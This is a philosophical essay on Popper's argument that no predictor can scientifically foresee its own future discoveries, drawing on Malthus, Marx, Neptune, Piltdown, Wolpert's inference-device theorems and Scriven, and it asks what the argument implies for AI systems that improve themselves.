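# Popper's argument that no system can predict the growth of its own knowledge, and what it implies for self-improving AI

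## What Popper argued and why

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was a Vienna-born philosopher, best known for the view that a theory counts as scientific only if experience could refute it. He also argued that nobody can predict the future course of human history by scientific methods, because what people know affects what they do, and nobody can know today what people will first find out tomorrow. Popper aimed this argument at political prophets, above all Marxists, but he stated it generally enough to cover any scientist, machine or society that tries to foresee its own discoveries. It therefore also bears on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help build their own successors.

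The English clergyman Thomas Malthus made a forecast of the kind Popper had in mind. In *An Essay on The Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus argued that unchecked population grows by multiplication (as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16) while the food supply grows only by addition (as in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5), so population eventually outgrows food. The philosopher Richard McDonough (2021) uses the case to explain Popper in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*. On his account, Malthus relied on the science of his day and forecast that mass starvation would soon become inevitable. Famines continued, but general starvation did not arrive, because later generations learned to grow more food, manage land better and limit births. Malthus could not have accounted for discoveries such as Fritz Haber's 1909 demonstration of how to make ammonia, the basis of artificial fertiliser, from the nitrogen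 in the air.

### Historicism and its followers

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (published in Spanish as *La miseria del historicismo*, 1972), Popper used "historicism" for the approach of those who believe that the main aim of the social sciences is to predict history, and that they can predict it by finding the rhythms, laws or trends that underlie its course. He explained that he chose an unfamiliar word so that nobody would be tempted to argue about what historicism "really" means. The review essay *Historical Laws* objected that philosophers already used the word for schools that stress the uniqueness of each culture, which is close to the opposite of a belief in general laws of development.

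McDonough lists Plato, Vico, Comte, Hegel, Mill, Spengler and Toynbee among the thinkers whom Popper counted as historicists, but Marx is the central case. Marx held that class struggle drives history from feudalism through capitalism and socialism to communism, without skipping a stage, and he compared his economic law with Newton's laws of motion. Popper called him a "false prophet", but he was less troubled that the prophecies failed than that Marx's readers learned from them to think that treating social problems scientifically means making prophecies.

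Popper had been a Marxist himself for a time, after throwing himself into left-wing politics in 1919, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. In a late interview, he described Marxism as a trap, because if science shows that communism must come, then anyone who resists it only adds to the deaths along the way, and everyone has a duty to help it arrive. (The interview appears in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, an essay against longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now.) For some years he kept his criticisms to himself, for fear of weakening the opposition to Hitler. According to *The Open Society*, a UCL Press chapter on his work, he stopped holding back when Hitler occupied Austria in March 1938. He dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* to the victims of the fascist and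 communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny".

Some twentieth-century Marxists held the historicist doctrine that Popper attacked, although the reviewer in *Historical Laws* often could not tell whom he was arguing against. Popper admitted that he had built arguments for historicism that no historicist had offered, so as to have a position worth attacking. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, cites the Soviet philosopher Abram Deborin, who credited Marx with a new science able to foresee the paths of history, and the Polish philosopher Adam Schaff, who made historical prediction a component of the science of history. Jordan finds that Popper's definition of historicism fits Schaff perfectly. It is less clear whether Marx held the doctrine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Hudelson argued in 1980 that Marx did not hold many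 of the tenets that Popper attributed to him.

### The refutation of 1957

Popper dated the main thesis of the book to the winter of 1919–20. He read a paper under its title at a friend's house in Brussels early in 1936, and a similar one soon afterwards to Friedrich von Hayek's seminar at the London School of Economics. A philosophical journal turned the manuscript down, and the journal *Economica* printed it in three parts in 1944 and 1945. In those articles he argued that historicism is a poor method, one that bears no fruit. That is a weaker claim than it may sound, since a poor method might still succeed in better hands. When the articles became a book in 1957, Popper conceded in a new preface that he had not actually refuted historicism in them. He had since found a refutation, he wrote, and its grounds were strictly logical. He summed it up in five statements, which run in substance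 as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. No rational or scientific method allows us to predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. There can then be no theoretical history, meaning a science of society that stands to history as theoretical physics stands to nature and that could support historical predictions.
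5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore a mistake, and historicism collapses.

Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions have to accept the first statement. This seems right, since an idea can have effects whatever caused it. In the Malthus case, the number of people a field can feed depends on what farmers know (statement 1). Malthus had no method for predicting in 1798 what farmers would know in 1950 (statement 2), so he could not predict how many people would be alive then or how well they would eat (statement 3).

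The third statement does not strictly follow from the first two. A writer for the Mises Institute objects that the argument, if correct, shows only that nobody can know all the important developments to come. Somebody might still know a few of them, perhaps including the end of capitalism. The objection is logically sound. Knowledge can strongly influence history without influencing every part of it, and Popper's wording allows for this, because he claimed to rule out prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may affect events. A historicist may therefore keep any forecast that no discovery could upset.

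It is hard to find a historical forecast that new knowledge could not upset. McDonough points out that Marx's books themselves added to knowledge in a way his theory did not allow for. Capitalists could read them, learn where capitalism was weak, and change their practices in time to prevent the revolution. Discoveries also upset Malthus's forecast, even though it concerned something as basic as hunger.

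### The decisive step

Popper called the second statement the decisive step, and he supported it in two ways. The first is a remark that if human knowledge grows at all, then "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He thought this convincing in itself but said it was not a proof. By this reasoning, anyone who could have written down Haber's process when Malthus was writing in 1798, with good reason to trust it, would already have had the process, so it would not have been future knowledge. This leaves open whether every way of predicting a discovery amounts to making it.

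The other support is a formal proof. Its conclusion, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes in English, is that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Popper held that a predictor that tries gets its answer only after the event, when the prediction has become a retrodiction, a statement about the past. He published a version of the proof in a 1950 paper on indeterminism in physics, which no longer satisfied him by 1957. The full treatment came out only in 1982, in *The Open Universe*, where he credited the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing. He extended the result to "societies" of predictors that exchange forecasts, and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. In the preface, he wrote that the proof was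 complicated, that simpler ones might exist, and that readers might suspect so formal an argument of having no real importance.

Popper believed that the past does not fix the future in every detail, but the preface does not appeal to this indeterminism to support the second statement. Some expositors do connect the two. McDonough traces the statement to Popper's indeterminism, which he illustrates with Popper's contrast between clocks, which run in good order, and clouds, which do not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* also says that the argument reflected this belief. But Popper explicitly included calculating machines in his proof, and they are clocks in this sense because each of their states determines the next. If the proof is sound, a historicist gains nothing by insisting that the world is deterministic.

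### Prediction and prophecy

Popper accepted that social scientists can make some predictions. He distinguished conditional scientific predictions, which have the form "if X takes place, then Y will take ...", from unconditional prophecies, which say simply that Y will take place. Natural scientists, he argued, mostly make conditional predictions. Astronomers derive their unconditional forecasts of eclipses from conditional laws together with the statement that the conditions hold, and they can do this centuries ahead only because the solar system is, in his words, "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Societies are none of these things, which gives Popper a second objection to historicism that does not depend on the growth of knowledge. A society whose members had stopped learning could still suffer an epidemic or an invasion that no forecaster had allowed for. He also complained that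 historicists mistake trends for laws, a related objection that matters most for forecasts that extend a curve.

Malthus's 1798 argument contains both a conditional statement and a forecast. The conditional is that if population doubles each generation and food supply grows by only a fixed amount, food per person must eventually fall. Nothing has since refuted this. The forecast of starvation also requires the premise that food supply will in fact grow by only a fixed amount. That premise is a claim about what farmers will learn, and later discoveries proved it false.

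Malthus's views on births failed in the same way. In the passage that the Modern History Sourcebook reprints, he observed that the passion between the sexes was as strong as it had been two or four thousand years before, and he therefore assumed that it would remain so. He may well have been right about the passion, but its connection with the number of births changed once people had better means of preventing them.

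Popper conceded that a social scientist can test a theory, such as an economic one, by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. His 1957 argument does not rule out such predictions. McDonough gives the example of a forecast, based on a precise description of the American economy in January 2016, that particular tax cuts would bring growth of 2 to 3% over twelve months, "barring catastrophes". He would not be as confident in a forecast for ten years, let alone fifty. Part of the reason must be that few discoveries reshape an economy within a year but many do over fifty years, so a long forecast also depends on what people will have learned.

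People who apply the argument to AI disagree about how much forecasting the concession allows. The essay against longtermism opens with the claim that Popper proved the future of humanity unpredictable, and on that ground it dismisses forecasts of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in most fields). Max Daniel, then of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had replied to an earlier essay in the same series. He allowed that Popper's proof might hold for a technical sense of "predict", but not for the everyday sense that matters in decisions, since people sensibly plan for climate change without being able to predict social and technological development. Daniel has the stronger case on the scope of the proof, because Popper confined his claim to scientific methods and to events that new knowledge may influence. But this does little to protect forecasts of superintelligence from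 Popper's argument, because few events depend more heavily on what researchers will discover.

### Foresight in a system that improves itself

How the argument applies to AI depends on what counts as knowledge and who is making the prediction. Knowledge, in Popper's sense, is what people or machines accept after testing. It need not be certain, since he held that even the best theory stays provisional. A lucky guess is not knowledge. If somebody had imagined Haber's process in 1798, nobody would yet have had reason to rely on it. The content of a discovery is what is discovered, such as a theorem with its proof, a theory, or a working design. (Popper also used "content" in a technical sense, for all the logical consequences of a theory.) Someone can predict that a discovery will occur without knowing its content. Malthus might have expected better ploughs without knowing how to build one.

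A predictor is any person, machine or group that derives statements about the future from present information. In a self-improvement process, an AI system makes changes to itself or designs its successors, and keeps some of them. A capability gain is a measured rise in what the system can do as a result of such a change, such as a higher score on a fixed test.

Malthus took no part in the work he failed to foresee. He was not a chemist, and a predictor who knew more chemistry might have done somewhat better. A self-improving system both makes the discoveries and forecasts them, so it is trying to predict its own future results, which is the case Popper's proof concerns. But it may know more about its own development than Malthus knew about farming, including its code, the record of its past gains, the computing power it will have, and the tests a new version must pass. Which of the insights,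 designs and capability gains that the process will produce can the system foresee?

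## Does predicting a discovery mean making it?

Popper's remark that nobody can anticipate today what people will know only tomorrow can seem obvious or bold, depending on its wording. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes it with the verb "anticipate", while McDonough quotes it with "know". The "know" version is true because of what "only" means: if people will know something only tomorrow, they do not know it today. The "anticipate" version is a stronger claim, because people anticipate many things, such as rain, without knowing that they will happen. Popper needs the stronger version, since historicists claim to foresee the future, not to know it as they know the past. Getting to it from the "know" version requires a further argument.

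### The argument in steps

A natural way to spell out the argument is this:

1. To predict a discovery by its content, a predictor must state that content.
2. A scientific prediction must come with grounds, meaning reasons that other people can check.
3. Anyone who can state the content of a discovery and give grounds for it already knows it.
4. So anyone who scientifically predicts the content of a discovery already knows it, and it is no longer future knowledge.

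The content of Haber's discovery is a recipe for ammonia that specifies the gases, temperature, pressure and catalyst, and the grounds are the chemistry that explains why it works.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to build a set. Popper's argument does not apply to their predictions, because they did not state the content of the invention. Nor does it apply to forecasts of when discoveries will come, how fast, or with what effects.

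In *Popper on Determinism* (1995), Peter Clark credits the philosopher Peter Urbach with effective criticism of Popper's arguments in a 1978 paper, "Is Any of Popper's Arguments Against Historicism Valid?" In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. The four steps above are valid in this sense, because anyone who grants the first three has to grant the last. A critic therefore has to show that one of the premises is false or that the conclusion is weaker than Popper needs.

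### Guesses and grounds

It is easy to state a future discovery. Given unlimited time, a short computer program could print all 27^1000 (about 10^1431) texts of 1,000 characters that use only the 26 letters and the space. They include a correct recipe for ammonia and many recipes that differ from it by a word and do not work. Nobody would credit the programmer with Haber's discovery, because the printout gives no reason to pick the right recipe over the wrong ones. A person who hit on the right recipe by luck would have no more reason to trust it than a reader who happened to open the printout at the right page.

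This also shows why the argument has to mention grounds, since Popper cannot have meant that every statement about future discoveries is false. Masrani makes a similar point in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, replying to Brett Hall, a podcaster who popularises the ideas of the physicist David Deutsch. Hall had written that all predictions involving people are prophecies. Masrani replies that if this means such predictions must always be wrong, anyone could reverse one and be right. If it were always wrong to predict that a landlord will be upset when his tenant stops paying rent, it would be safe to predict that he will not be upset. But that is also a prediction about a person, so it would have to be wrong too. Similarly, either chemists would learn to make ammonia from the air by 1950 or they would not, and somebody in 1798 could have asserted whichever was true, but nobody then had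 a scientific reason to assert one rather than the other.

Popper denied only that people can predict the growth of knowledge "by rational or scientific methods". McDonough agrees that Popper's argument refutes theories like that of Marx, who claimed to have a science of history. But he thinks the qualification exempts one of Popper's main targets, Oswald Spengler, who relied on an intuitive feeling for the destiny of cultures when he predicted the decline of the West.

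McDonough seems to be right about the logic. But the exemption is of little use to anyone who has to act on a forecast. If Spengler gives no reasons that others can check, his readers can't tell his intuition from a guess.

### When a conjecture becomes knowledge

An untested conjecture is more than a guess, because whoever proposes it usually has some reason for it. Popper thought that science grows when somebody proposes a theory to solve a problem and people then try to find its errors. A discovery can therefore have two dates, one when somebody first thinks of the theory and another when scientists accept it. Einstein completed the general theory of relativity in 1915, and Arthur Eddington's expeditions tested its prediction of how the sun bends starlight during an eclipse in 1919. The young Popper admired the theory because it risked failing such a test. Between 1915 and 1919, anyone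 who could follow the theory could study it, but it had not yet passed the test that won it wide acceptance.

Suppose that a forecaster in 1900 had predicted that Einstein would be the first person to think of general relativity, and had written out the theory to show what he meant. His prediction would have been false as soon as he made it, because he would have thought of the theory first. It makes no difference whether he had any grounds. If a discovery happens when somebody first thinks of a theory, then predicting its content does mean making it, and the claim is correct without any further premise. (The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later made a related point about new concepts.)

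Predicting that scientists will accept a theory does not mean that they already accept it. A physicist in 1916 could have written out general relativity and predicted that astronomers would confirm it within five years. The prediction does not refute itself, because it does not imply that anybody has confirmed the theory yet. The physicist would also have had some grounds for it, such as the theory's success in explaining an oddity in the orbit of Mercury. If "knowledge" means what scientists accept after testing, he would have predicted the content of knowledge that they did not yet have.

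The discovery of Neptune is a harder case for Popper, because the grounds for predicting it were excellent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper liked to cite it as an example of a critical test. Nineteenth-century astronomers had found that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier, working independently, assumed that the theory was correct and that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit, and they calculated where it must be. Johann Galle then looked for it from the Berlin observatory and found it.

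Before Galle observed Neptune, Adams and Leverrier could state what he would find and give grounds for it. If that was already knowledge, they made the discovery and Galle only confirmed it, as the third step of the argument requires. If it was not yet knowledge, they scientifically predicted a piece of knowledge before anybody had it, and Popper's claim is false.

The second description seems closer to the truth. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, a critic of Popper, argued that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would not have given up Newton's theory. They might have blamed the earth's atmosphere, or supposed that a belt of asteroids was hiding the planet. Lakatos was objecting to the idea of critical tests, but his example also shows that the search could have failed for reasons the calculation did not cover. Adams and Leverrier had strong grounds for their claim, but astronomers still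 had to check it with a telescope.

A defender of Popper can reply that Adams and Leverrier's calculation was itself the discovery, and that nobody could have predicted its result without doing it. This is reasonable, but it gives up the claim about accepted knowledge and keeps only the claim about when the content first appears. Alternatively, the defender can restrict the third step to predictors whose grounds justify accepting the content without further tests. Such a predictor does already know the content. The restricted argument is sound, but it allows predictions on any grounds that fall short of that standard, even strong ones.

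The philosopher of science Alex Rosenberg sets a standard for knowledge that leaves the same possibility open. In *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction* (1993), he sides with the logical positivists, who made predictive success a condition of scientific knowledge, and holds that any addition to that knowledge must withstand tests of its predictions. He admits that philosophers have not managed to say precisely what this involves, but regards the remaining problems as technicalities.

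By Rosenberg's standard, the position of Neptune added to knowledge only when somebody had checked it. Popper would have agreed that the test matters, but he thought passing it shows only that nobody has refuted the claim so far, whereas Rosenberg thinks it helps to certify the claim as knowledge. On either view, people can state a result and have reasons for it before it counts as known.

The time between predicting a discovery and having grounds to accept it depends on the kind of discovery. In mathematics it can be zero. In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat claimed that no cube is the sum of two cubes, and that the same holds for all higher powers. For more than three centuries, anybody could predict that someone would one day prove this. But predicting the proof itself would have meant giving it, and a proof supplies its own grounds, so Popper's claim holds exactly in this case.

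A design always exists for some time before anyone knows whether it works. The drawings of a new engine may be complete and well reasoned, but someone still has to build the engine to find out whether it runs. A self-improving AI system would often be in the same position. It might write out a successor in full and still have to run it to learn whether it scores higher.

Even a complete and accepted theory leaves discoveries to be made. Popper stressed that theories usually have logical consequences their authors never considered, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives Einstein's special theory of relativity as an example. Someone who had predicted the whole theory in 1900 would still not have foreseen everything physicists later derived from it.

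### Predicting what people will accept

A predictor can make claims about scientists as well as about the physical world, such as where a planet is. The Mises Institute writer thinks Popper overlooked this, and that nothing in Popper's argument stops anyone from predicting what people will come to accept as knowledge. A person might have grounds for believing that physicists will accept a theory without having grounds for believing that the theory is true.

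Usually, though, grounds for predicting that physicists will accept a theory T are also grounds for believing T, because physicists try to accept only theories that pass good tests. Suppose a predictor is 95% confident that physicists will accept T by 2050, and 90% confident that T is true if they accept it. She must then be at least 85.5% confident that T is true, since 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. If she trusts physicists and is nearly sure what they will conclude, she has a strong reason to believe T, even if she has never studied the evidence herself.

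The inference fails when the predictor expects people to accept something false. In 1912 the amateur collector Charles Dawson and the geologist Arthur Smith Woodward announced that bones from a gravel pit at Piltdown, in Sussex, belonged to an early human with a large brain and an ape-like jaw. Many British experts accepted the claim. In 1953 investigators showed that somebody had combined pieces of a human skull with an ape's jaw and stained them to look old.

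Whoever planted the bones had good reason to expect experts to accept the find, because he had made the evidence to suit what they hoped to discover. He had no reason to believe in the early human, since he knew the find was fake. In the calculation above, his confidence that the claim was true if experts accepted it was zero, so the lower limit on his confidence in the claim was also zero.

Popper would find it hard to deny that the Piltdown Man forger predicted the growth of knowledge, although his defenders will say that what spread after 1912 was an error. Knowledge in Popper's sense need not be certain, and he held that scientists have to decide which observation reports to accept, because experience alone cannot justify a report. Lakatos objected that scientists who follow this method may reject a true theory and accept a false one. If knowledge is what people accept after testing,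 then the experts' belief in Piltdown Man looks like knowledge, as far as anyone but the forger could tell before 1953, and the forger foresaw its content.

The distinction between acceptance and truth matters for Popper's larger argument because people act on what they accept. Doctors who believed that bleeding cured fevers bled their patients, even though the belief was false. A historicist who could predict which theories people will accept would know most of what he needs about the influence of ideas on history, without knowing whether any of the theories was correct. Popper's first statement, that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, is therefore most plausible if "knowledge" means accepted belief. But it is sometimes possible to predict which beliefs people will accept.

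However, the opening is narrower than the Piltdown case suggests. The forger did not have to predict what anybody would invent, because he had invented the early human himself, and he knew more about the bones than the experts did. He also had to keep his reasons secret. If he had published them with his prediction, the experts would have learned that the bones were fakes and rejected them. Masrani discusses the general problem that a prediction can change what it predicts, which Popper called the Oedipus effect. The effect is almost unavoidable here, since anyone who explains to a community why it will accept a falsehood gives it a reason not to. Such a prediction can succeed only if it stays out of the public discussion in which people test scientific claims.

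A system that predicts its own future conclusions can't rely on an outsider who knows more than it does. Suppose it expects to accept T tomorrow, after testing, but sees no reason today to think that T is true. Then it must either distrust its tests or expect something to corrupt them. If it trusts its tests, strongly expecting T to pass them already gives it a strong reason to believe T, so its prediction about itself is also a prediction about the world.

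### Is the argument true by definition?

The Mises Institute writer's main objection is that Popper's second statement (that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow) is empty. People in the future will still know most of today's mathematics and science, he points out, so anybody can predict a good part of their knowledge. A follower of Popper will answer that Popper meant knowledge that people do not have yet. The writer replies that Popper has then defined future knowledge as what nobody knows now, so it is trivially true that nobody knows any of it now. If somebody did predict a future theory successfully, Popper would stop counting it as future knowledge.

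He compares Popper to a professor who sets a multiple-choice exam and tells his students that they will get some questions wrong, because nobody can know the right answer to a question whose right answer they do not know. The professor's reason is correct, but it does not show that there are any such questions, since some of the students may know every answer. Likewise, Popper's argument does not show that people in the future will know anything that nobody knows today.

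The word "cannot" in Popper's remark is another problem. A bachelor cannot be married, but any particular bachelor can marry this afternoon and stop being one. Similarly, people cannot know today what they will know only tomorrow, but the argument does not rule out their making any particular one of tomorrow's discoveries today, in which case it would no longer be tomorrow's. The short argument therefore does not identify any theory, proof or design that a present-day predictor could not reach.

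Popper can reply that he claimed only a conditional. His remark begins "if there is such a thing as growing human knowledge", and the Stanford Encyclopedia likewise says that if the future holds any new discoveries, nobody can predict them now. A conditional that is true by definition can still be useful once somebody shows that its first half is true. The professor's remark, for example, would worry a student who had good reason to think that he did not know all the answers.

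There is plenty of evidence that the condition holds for human knowledge. The Mises Institute writer says he would bet that things people do not know now will influence history, but he denies that logic alone can establish this. He is right, and Popper's claim to have refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons" goes too far. The conclusion depends on the factual premise that people will go on making discoveries that matter. If they stopped, the argument would give no reason to doubt a historical forecast.

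Even a philosopher who set out to defend Popper's argument against its critics has concluded that it rests on a weak historicism of its own. This view is understandable because Popper criticized historicists for mistaking trends for laws and extending them into the future, but the growth of knowledge, and its influence on history, is itself a trend. Anyone who uses his argument to show that the next century is unpredictable has to assume that this trend will continue.

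Popper's reliance on a trend is embarrassing, but perhaps less damaging than it sounds. Marx's followers needed history to pass through particular stages in a particular order, whereas Popper needs only some important discoveries to occur, of any kind and at any time. The record of the last few centuries supports this assumption far better than it supports any theory of stages. Popper could also drop the trend and shift the burden of proof. A historicist who makes a firm forecast must give grounds for thinking that no discovery will upset it, and Popper's conditional prevents him from doing so by listing the discoveries to come. He can appeal to physics if only a perpetual-motion machine would upset his forecast, but Malthus had no such grounds for ruling out the discoveries that could upset his forecast of starvation.

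Another disagreement is over how much of historicism survives this. In *Flogging a Straw Man*, the philosopher Angus Taylor calls the argument apparently "unassailable" if its purpose is to show that nobody can know the exact future states of a society. But he thinks there might still be broad patterns of social development, comparable to the stages in the life of an organism. Biologists can predict that a tadpole will become a frog without knowing which pond it will live in. Taylor thinks Marx did not need even these patterns. On his reading, Marx's general theory of history assumes that no society willingly gives up the technology it has, which implies that productive powers tend to increase. This is a claim about the growth of knowledge that does not specify what will be invented.

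Taylor is right that Popper's argument does not exclude broad patterns, but his comparison with organisms is weaker. Biologists have watched many tadpoles grow up, and a tadpole cannot learn something that lets it skip a stage. Historians have far fewer societies to compare, and a society can learn from the others or from a theory about itself. A pattern that held in past societies may therefore fail in a later one whose members know something the earlier ones did not.

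Masrani gives a more modest example of a prediction that survives Popper's argument. He predicted that Hall would either rebut his post or publicly change his mind, although he expected some new knowledge to arise before the reply. The prediction covered both outcomes, so it did not depend on what Hall would learn. Forecasts of this kind are safer when they depend less on what people discover, but they are also less informative about it.

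The short argument also does not rule out a predictor so powerful that it works out today everything it would otherwise have discovered later, since people could in principle make any particular discovery early. Such a predictor would foresee its whole intellectual future because it would have nothing left to discover. To exclude this possibility, as he wanted to, Popper needed to prove a limit on what a predictor can compute about itself and how quickly, and that limit does not follow from a definition of future knowledge.

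## Why a predictor cannot always foresee its own results

Popper tried to prove that no predictor can calculate all its own future results in time, which would rule out a predictor that makes all its discoveries early. His two-part 1950 paper "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics" contains one version of the proof, and *The Open Universe* contains a fuller one. He wrote the material for the fuller version while working on the English translation of his first major work. According to the London Review of Books, the text had reached its published form by 1962.

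Popper directed the proof against what he called "scientific" determinism, the idea that science could in principle predict any event as precisely as anyone likes. The idea goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all its parts. For such an intellect, Laplace wrote, nothing would be uncertain. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, lists the conditions that Popper placed on a predictor. It knows all the laws of physics and can do all the relevant mathematics, but it is a physical object and part of the system it is trying to predict. Because of this last condition, the predictor must also predict itself, which an intellect outside the world would not have to do.

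### Popper's proof

In outline, the proof runs as follows:

1. To predict what a system will do, a machine needs a complete description of the system's present state.
2. If the machine is part of the system, the description has to cover the machine itself, including the memory that holds the description.
3. The machine's calculation is one of the things that will happen in the system, so the machine also has to predict how its own calculation will go and what result it will produce.
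4. The machine does not have that result until it has finished calculating, and by then the result is no longer in the future.

The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* similarly sets out to write the story of his life, and after a year he has covered only the first day. He notices that he now has 364 more days to write about than when he started, so at that rate he falls further behind the longer he writes. A machine that tries to keep a complete record of its own state seems to fall behind in the same way, because each entry changes its memory and so requires another entry.

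But a system can avoid this regress by describing itself briefly. The entry "the second half of the memory is a copy of the first half" describes a large amount of memory in a few words, and it stays true when it is copied into the second half with everything else. Programmers also know how to write programs that print their own complete text. Tristram falls behind only because he writes at such length, and he could catch up immediately by writing "and then I spent a year on this book".

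Timing is a more serious problem. Suppose an engineer builds two identical machines, gives them the same data, and asks each to predict what the other will eventually print. The machines go through the same steps at the same speed, so neither can finish its prediction before the other has finished printing. A machine that tries to predict itself is no better off. If the engineer speeds up one of the machines, it may be able to predict the slower one's output in advance, but it still can't do the same for its own.

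This reasoning is convincing only if the machine has no shortcut. Suppose a machine adds 7 to a running total once a second, starting from zero, for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. It can find its final total at once by multiplying. Popper could correctly reply that the multiplication is now part of the machine's calculation, and that the machine could not have had the product before it multiplied. But this means only that the machine has made its discovery early. It leaves open how much of its future a machine with good shortcuts could work out today.

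Popper also looked for a logical obstacle that no shortcut could remove. On Takács's account, he derived it from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose rules a machine could check, cannot prove some true statements of arithmetic. Takács notes that Popper's argument depends on whether the theorem applies to physical predictors. This is not obvious, because the theorem is about what someone could prove with unlimited time, while a predictor has to give a particular answer before a particular event.

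### A question that no machine can answer correctly

The physicist David Wolpert published a simpler proof of a similar limit in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and restated it more plainly in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). He starts from the fact that anyone who claims to have observed, predicted or remembered something should be able to answer questions about it correctly. He then defines an "inference device" using only this ability. The definition involves the following:

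- *U* is the set of all possible histories of the universe, across all of time, that obey its laws. A single history is *u*.
- *X* is the setup of the device. In each history, *X*(*u*) is the question that the device is considering, together with any other settings it has.
- *Y* is the device's conclusion. In each history, *Y*(*u*) is 1 if the device answers yes and −1 if it answers no.
- Γ is the thing that the device has to find out, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy or clear at noon. It also has a definite value, Γ(*u*), in each history.

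A device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup *x* that guarantees the right answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?". This means that in every history *u* where *X*(*u*) = *x*, the device answers yes if Γ(*u*) = γ and no otherwise. To infer whether the sky will be cloudy or clear at noon, a device needs one setup that guarantees the right answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another that does the same for "Will it be clear?".

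Wolpert's first theorem is that for every device there is something it cannot infer. The proof takes Γ to be the device's own conclusion, *Y*. The device then needs a setup that guarantees the right answer to "Will your answer be yes?" and one that guarantees the right answer to "Will your answer be no?". The question about yes causes no difficulty, since either answer to it is correct. The question about no is different:

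1. If the device answers yes, then its answer is not no, so it is wrong.
2. If the device answers no, then its answer is no, so it should have said yes, and it is wrong again.
3. The device cannot give any other answer.
4. So no setup guarantees the right answer, and the device does not infer its own conclusion.

In symbols, the device would need *Y*(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*), which is impossible when *Y*(*u*) is either 1 or −1.

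Wolpert's definition counts a device as successful if any setup produces the right answers, even a setup that has nothing to do with the question and works by accident. This loose definition makes the theorem stronger, and it means that rewording the question does not help.

The question does not have to mention the device. Suppose that the states the universe could be in at noon if the device says yes at eleven are all different from those it could be in if the device says no. At ten, somebody asks the device whether the universe will be outside the first group of states at noon. This is a question about the state of the world at noon, but the device will get it wrong whatever it says. The question is very artificial, however, because nobody could pick out the group without knowing how the device works.

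The proof makes no use of the device's speed or memory, so increasing them changes nothing. Wolpert points out that the result would still hold in a finite universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, for signals that travel faster than light, and for machines that can solve problems no ordinary computer can. It would hold even if somebody gave the device the answer in advance. Suppose an engineer studies the wiring, sees that the device is about to answer no, and feeds in a slip of paper saying so. If the device then answers yes, both the slip and the device are wrong. Popper thought that a machine could learn its own result once it was too late to count as a prediction, but waiting does not help with this question, because the question is about the device's answer itself.

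The theorem rules out only a device that is guaranteed to be right about everything. A machine might still answer a million questions about its own future and get only one wrong. It might also predict a future result correctly by luck, or come close enough to be useful, for instance by estimating to within a minute how long its next task will take.

A machine can do better still if it is allowed to give no answer, whereas Wolpert's definition requires a yes or no. When asked whether its answer will be no, such a machine can avoid a mistake by not answering. It could therefore be right every time it answers, though it would have to leave some questions unanswered.

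### More predictors and more computing power

A second machine can often predict what the first one cannot. An engineer with a faster computer and a good description of the device may know that it will answer no. Laplace might therefore build a new predictor for each question that the old ones cannot answer, and put an overseer in charge of choosing among them. Wolpert replies that Laplace, his predictors and the overseer together form a single device, so there is something that the whole team cannot infer. Popper makes a similar argument when he extends his own proof to societies of predictors. Once the members of a group exchange forecasts, each member's actions depend on the others' forecasts, so the group cannot predict its own future without predicting its own forecasts.

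Two machines cannot make up for each other's failures by predicting each other, either. Wolpert proves this for any two machines that can be set up independently, meaning that a question put to one never limits which questions can be put to the other. In his example, someone asks Bob whether Alice is about to think "yes", and at the same time asks Alice whether Bob is about to think something other than "yes". If Bob thinks "yes" and is right, Alice thinks "yes", but then she is right only if Bob is not thinking "yes". If Bob thinks "no" and is right, Alice thinks "no", but then she is right only if Bob is thinking "yes". So they cannot both be right.

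It follows that in any group of independent machines, at most one can infer the conclusions of all the others. A large computer may be able to predict a hundred small ones, but then none of the small ones can reliably predict the large one.

Extra speed helps a predictor with other machines, but never with all of them. Suppose a predictor can answer any question about a program within a million steps. A programmer can then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what the predictor says it will do. This program takes slightly more than a million steps, and the predictor gets it wrong. A predictor with ten million steps could run the program to the end and see what it does, but the programmer can write another program that this predictor gets wrong.

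The philosopher Michael Scriven thought he could prove something stronger about people. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes a chooser determined not to do what a predictor expects. A footballer taking a penalty against a goalkeeper who has a file on him could be such a chooser. In this case, Scriven's conditions are that the footballer can shoot left or right, chooses rationally, cares more about surprising the goalkeeper than about which side he shoots to, knows what is in the file, and has time to work out what follows from it.

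Suppose the file implies that the footballer will shoot left. He works this out too, so he shoots right, which means the file contained an error. If the file contains no errors, it cannot imply that he will shoot to either side. The goalkeeper may still guess correctly, but Scriven does not count a guess as a prediction, since the goalkeeper has no reason to be confident in it.

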